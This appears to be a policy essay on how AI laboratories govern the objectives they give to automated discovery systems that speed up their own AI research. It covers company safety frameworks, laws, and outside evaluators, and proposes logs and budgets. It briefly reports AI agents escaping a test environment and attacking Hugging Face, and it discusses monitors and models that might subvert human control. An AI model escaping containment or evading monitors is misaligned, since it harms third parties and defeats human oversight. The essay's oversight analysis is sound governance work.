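| Google chooses the Gemini model that will write the candidates | Review of "high-risk internal deployments", if the model has reached certain capability levels | No, only the use of the model |
| AlphaEvolve runs the search | The same review, if it applies | No |
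| Engineers test the winning kernel | None | No |
| The kernel goes into the training code | None, since deployment safeguards are not required for "further development" | No |
| Google releases the new model | Assessment of dangerous capabilities before the first external release | No |

The choice of model is the only step before release at which the framework might require a review. Google DeepMind defines a high-risk internal deployment as one where employees use a model in ways that could enable severe threats, and gives automating machine learning research as an example. Before such a deployment, an "appropriate governance function" must judge the remaining risk acceptable. A kernel search might well count as automated research, although a person still chooses the problem.

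But the requirement begins only when the model reaches one of the framework's capability levels. The lowest relevant level concerns a model's stealth and awareness of its own situation, which might let it undermine human control. A reviewer at that level would ask whether Gemini could insert something harmful into the kernel, which concerns harm from the model's behaviour. The review also covers a model and a type of use, so one approval could cover a hundred later kernels.

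The framework also doesn't make clear who would carry out the review. Its governance section is a single paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but doesn't name a committee. A commentary on the update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls this section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement. Google may have stricter procedures that it doesn't publish, but outsiders can't hold the company to them.

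The framework covers only frontier models that can perform a wide range of tasks, so some discovery systems would fall outside it. AlphaTensor, which learned from number puzzles and can do only one task, would not be covered even if it found an algorithm that made training much cheaper. AlphaEvolve is covered only because Gemini writes its candidates.

OpenAI has tightened its internal controls more than its published framework suggests. *Managing frontier AI risk*, a company post from November 2026, describes a safety review that each model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI also monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, this includes all internal traffic through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

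These checks came after OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and, in July, attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI replayed the incident and found that the new monitors could have alerted its staff about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the breach. The monitors detect misbehavior, so they would not flag an agent that spent the night making a training kernel faster at an engineer's request.

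### What the companies' thresholds measure

All three leading companies treat AI research as a danger in its own right, because rapid progress could leave people too little time to deal with new risks. The table gives their main thresholds. OpenAI's thresholds come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was rewriting by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

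| Company and level | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | People have used the model to speed up AI development, and progress is substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security, and a safety case for high-risk internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at a similar cost | The same, with even stronger security |
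| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as a very good mid-career engineer for every researcher, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | Fully automated AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic | A sustained doubling of the speed of progress | Anthropic discusses its position in its risk reports |

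These thresholds concern a model's ability or the total speed of progress, not any single objective. A kernel that cuts training time by 1% would hardly affect either. Even at OpenAI's High level, the only specific requirement for self-improvement is better security, which makes the model harder to steal but does not limit what OpenAI's researchers do with it.

Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold comes closest to taking objectives into account, because it depends on what people have done with a model. The company says it may use information about its own progress to judge whether it has reached the threshold. It also expects acceleration to come from models built into larger systems. AlphaEvolve fits that description, so a record of its results would be useful evidence for this test. But the threshold gives no number for "substantially", so Google DeepMind decides how much acceleration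 is enough.

Measuring the total captures savings from engineers, open-source tools and better chips as well as from discovery systems, so a laboratory cannot avoid the measure by getting the same savings from another source. But an acceleration appears in the total only after the improvements that caused it are in use.

A company also has to judge whether it has crossed its own red line for self-improvement. The critique *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that outside organisations helped test GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but that self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluators. It argues that independent bodies should decide when a company has crossed the line, because the company stands to lose a great deal if it has.

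### How small savings add up

The gap between a 1% saving and a doubled pace can be expressed as time. Call a laboratory's computing power, adjusted for how efficiently it trains, its *effective computing*. Suppose this normally grows by a factor *g* each year and that progress keeps step with it. A saving of a fraction *s* on the whole training bill multiplies effective computing by 1/(1 − *s*), which brings the next model forward by

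*t* = ln(1/(1 − *s*)) / ln *g* years.

If *g* is 10 (an illustrative figure) and *s* is 1%, then *t* is about a day and a half, which is too little to justify a committee meeting.

To double its pace for a year, the laboratory would need an extra factor of ten. That takes about 229 savings of 1%, or more than four a week, and each would look trivial to the person who proposed it. The laboratory would need as many again the next year to keep up the pace. Meeting OpenAI's fivefold test would take about 916 a year. Engineers working by hand could hardly keep finding savings this quickly, but a company with thousands of automated searches might come closer.

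Faster kernels cannot supply all of these savings, because a chip has a maximum speed. If training already runs at 40% of that maximum, perfect kernels would make it 2.5 times as fast, equivalent to only 91 savings of 1%. After that, the laboratory would need training methods that require less arithmetic, or chips that do more of it. Small savings can add up to a large acceleration, but a sustained doubling also requires better methods. It is therefore more important to watch objectives whose evaluator trains a model than those whose evaluator times a kernel.

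Recent evidence supports this. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, spent about 11 weeks from August to October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If so, Anthropic's extra speed came mainly from better research rather than from more computing, which a faster kernel provides.

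The 95% confidence interval for METR's estimate ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Dozens of 1% savings would go undetected in a range this wide, so we can learn little about individual projects from the total. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic's staff also estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them around 12 times as productive. Even if they were right about their own tasks, the company's overall progress had only about doubled.

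### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is the clearest American law on developers' internal use of AI models. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use, normally every three months.

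However, the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and it covers only certain kinds of incident, such as help with making a weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. A cheaper training run is not such an incident, so the law doesn't require a developer to report it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will impose broadly similar duties.

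The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. For the most capable models, the code concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one company interprets these duties. OpenAI wrote it to satisfy both the Californian law and the European code, and applies it to models it has released. It covers internal use only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model might get around human oversight. It lists self-improvement as one possible cause of losing control. The framework therefore doesn't cover an engineer's use of a model to make training cheaper if the model remains under human control.

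The Californian reports could still become useful for governing the objectives that companies give their AI systems. A state office already receives regular information about internal use from the companies that matter most. If legislators wanted to know how much of that use went into improving AI, they could expand the reports instead of creating a new authority.

### Outside reviewers in 2026

Companies have voluntarily gone further than the law requires, especially since the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, compared with under 1% in February. OpenAI uses a different measure. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. Both figures roughly indicate how much work AI does, but not which problems it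 works on. An agent checking a model for dangerous behaviour and an agent tuning a training run could count equally.

METR's study of Anthropic went much deeper and found a difference between what the company had told the public and what its data suggested. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

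A hard threshold of two is difficult to apply to an estimate like this. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the stronger view of METR's Ajeya Cotra that Anthropic seems to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic promised its own analysis of where it stood.

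The public cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers accelerate. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to verify, but said that publishing the causes of the speedup could give rivals "a roadmap".

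He has a point, and it applies especially to objectives. A list of the problems that had sped up a laboratory's research would be one of the most useful documents a competitor could read. This is a good reason not to publish the list, but it also strengthens the case for letting a trusted inspector see it.

It is unclear whether companies will give inspectors that access. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down, and the company pledged to let independent evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that evaluators at OpenAI would also have "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US government and six technology companies. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the accord includes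 independent assessments of the companies' safety controls.

OpenAI announced its first assessments on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations have the following tasks:

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a study of its monitors still under discussion |
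| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of alignment |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

All four tasks concern the behaviour of models, so none of the assessors would have reason to review a faster kernel. Mowshowitz adds in a later post, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

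Assessors also seem to have much less access than employees do. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months at OpenAI, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

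Informal conversations matter for reviewing objectives because an engineer may formally describe a scheduling problem without mentioning AI, but tell colleagues in messages exactly who needs the extra computing.

### Logs, budgets and prior review

Well before these pilots, Charlotte Stix, Matteo Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research argued for rules on companies' internal use of AI in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). They warned that a company could use AI to speed up its own AI research out of public view, and might then lose control of its systems or gain so much power that nobody could hold it to account. Among other measures, they proposed policies on who inside a company may use an advanced system and for what purposes, with a dedicated team and an oversight board to apply them. They also wanted companies to share selected information with governments.

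A rule about what a discovery system may be used for is already a way of governing its objectives. The obvious starting point is an internal log of the problems the owner submits to its own system. An owner could keep a far better log of its own searches than of its customers', because it has the evaluator, knows which results its engineers adopted and pays for the computing. Each entry would need only the objective, the final evaluator, the measured improvement and the amount of AI computing the result affects.

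Such a log could also keep a running total. Suppose engineers adopt 40 results in three months, and each cuts the cost of training by 0.3%. Together they cut it by about 11%, which is equal to 19 days of normal progress at the tenfold yearly growth assumed earlier. A board could reasonably discuss a gain of that size every quarter, although each result alone adds less than half a day.

A company that already monitors its agents should be able to collect the information without much difficulty. OpenAI's monitors include investigative agents that read transcripts and system records, and the company could have these agents label objectives that advance AI as well as misbehaviour. But the labels would be unreliable for borderline cases such as job scheduling, and people would have to check the largest of these cases.

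A company could also set a compute budget for AI-advancing objectives. This works better than a cap on all searches, which the company could meet by cutting mathematics instead. The budget would still reduce the benefit by a smaller proportion than it reduces compute, because engineers would drop their least promising searches first. For example, suppose that of ten searches, one would save $3 million, one $2 million, three $1 million each, and five $400,000 each. Halving the budget would remove half the searches but only $2 million of the $10 million in savings, if the engineers can tell in advance which five are best. They usually can't predict this accurately, but they can probably do better than chance.

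A budget that limits searches is also a poor way to limit acceleration when searches take little compute, and a kernel search may take very little compared with the training run it shortens. A company would do better to budget the savings it adopts, for instance by allowing itself no more than 30 days of extra progress a year from its discovery systems. The figure would be rough, and staff would argue over it, but it would measure the acceleration itself.

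A company could then reserve prior review for a small number of objectives. The best candidates are those whose evaluator trains a model and measures its ability, because waiting until the company decides whether to adopt the results may be too late. The company could also require review for any single saving above some limit, such as 2% of its training bill, and cover everything else through the quarterly total.

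Outsiders should see the log, because the people inside a company who approve its objectives usually benefit from them too. METR's work at Anthropic is a useful precedent, since an inspector who could see internal figures reached a less reassuring conclusion than the public report did. The precedent is imperfect because METR depends on being invited back. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* also notes that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but that AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

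### Is cheaper training just ordinary engineering?

Many engineers would find such review excessive. Every software company tries to make its programs faster, and nobody asks a bank to justify a more efficient database. If a 1% saving on training needs review, then so does a better compiler, a new generation of chips or a talented new employee, each of which may contribute more. A laboratory could also use the computing freed by a faster kernel to serve existing customers, run medical research or test models for safety instead of training larger models, or it could buy fewer chips and save electricity. If it stopped to review such work, it would fall behind competitors that didn't.

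This objection seems right for a single saving. A faster kernel is usually harmless, and asking a committee to approve it would waste everybody's time. The laboratory may also do valuable things with the computing it saves.

But an AI laboratory, unlike a bank, tends to put what it saves into more AI development. Suppose it has set aside $1 billion to train its next model, and better kernels cut the cost of training by 10%. If it still spends the full $1 billion, it gets about 11% more training, and the whole saving goes into a more capable model. If it had instead fixed the size of the training run in advance, the same kernels would free $100 million for something else. The engineers do the same work in both cases, so reviewing the kernels one by one would not reveal where the saving went.

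The executives who decide how to use the savings should therefore answer the question. They can do so without slowing down any engineer, as long as someone has tracked the total savings. They could commit to a maximum amount of effective computing for the next model and count efficiency gains towards it. This would suit companies whose leaders have called for a slower pace.
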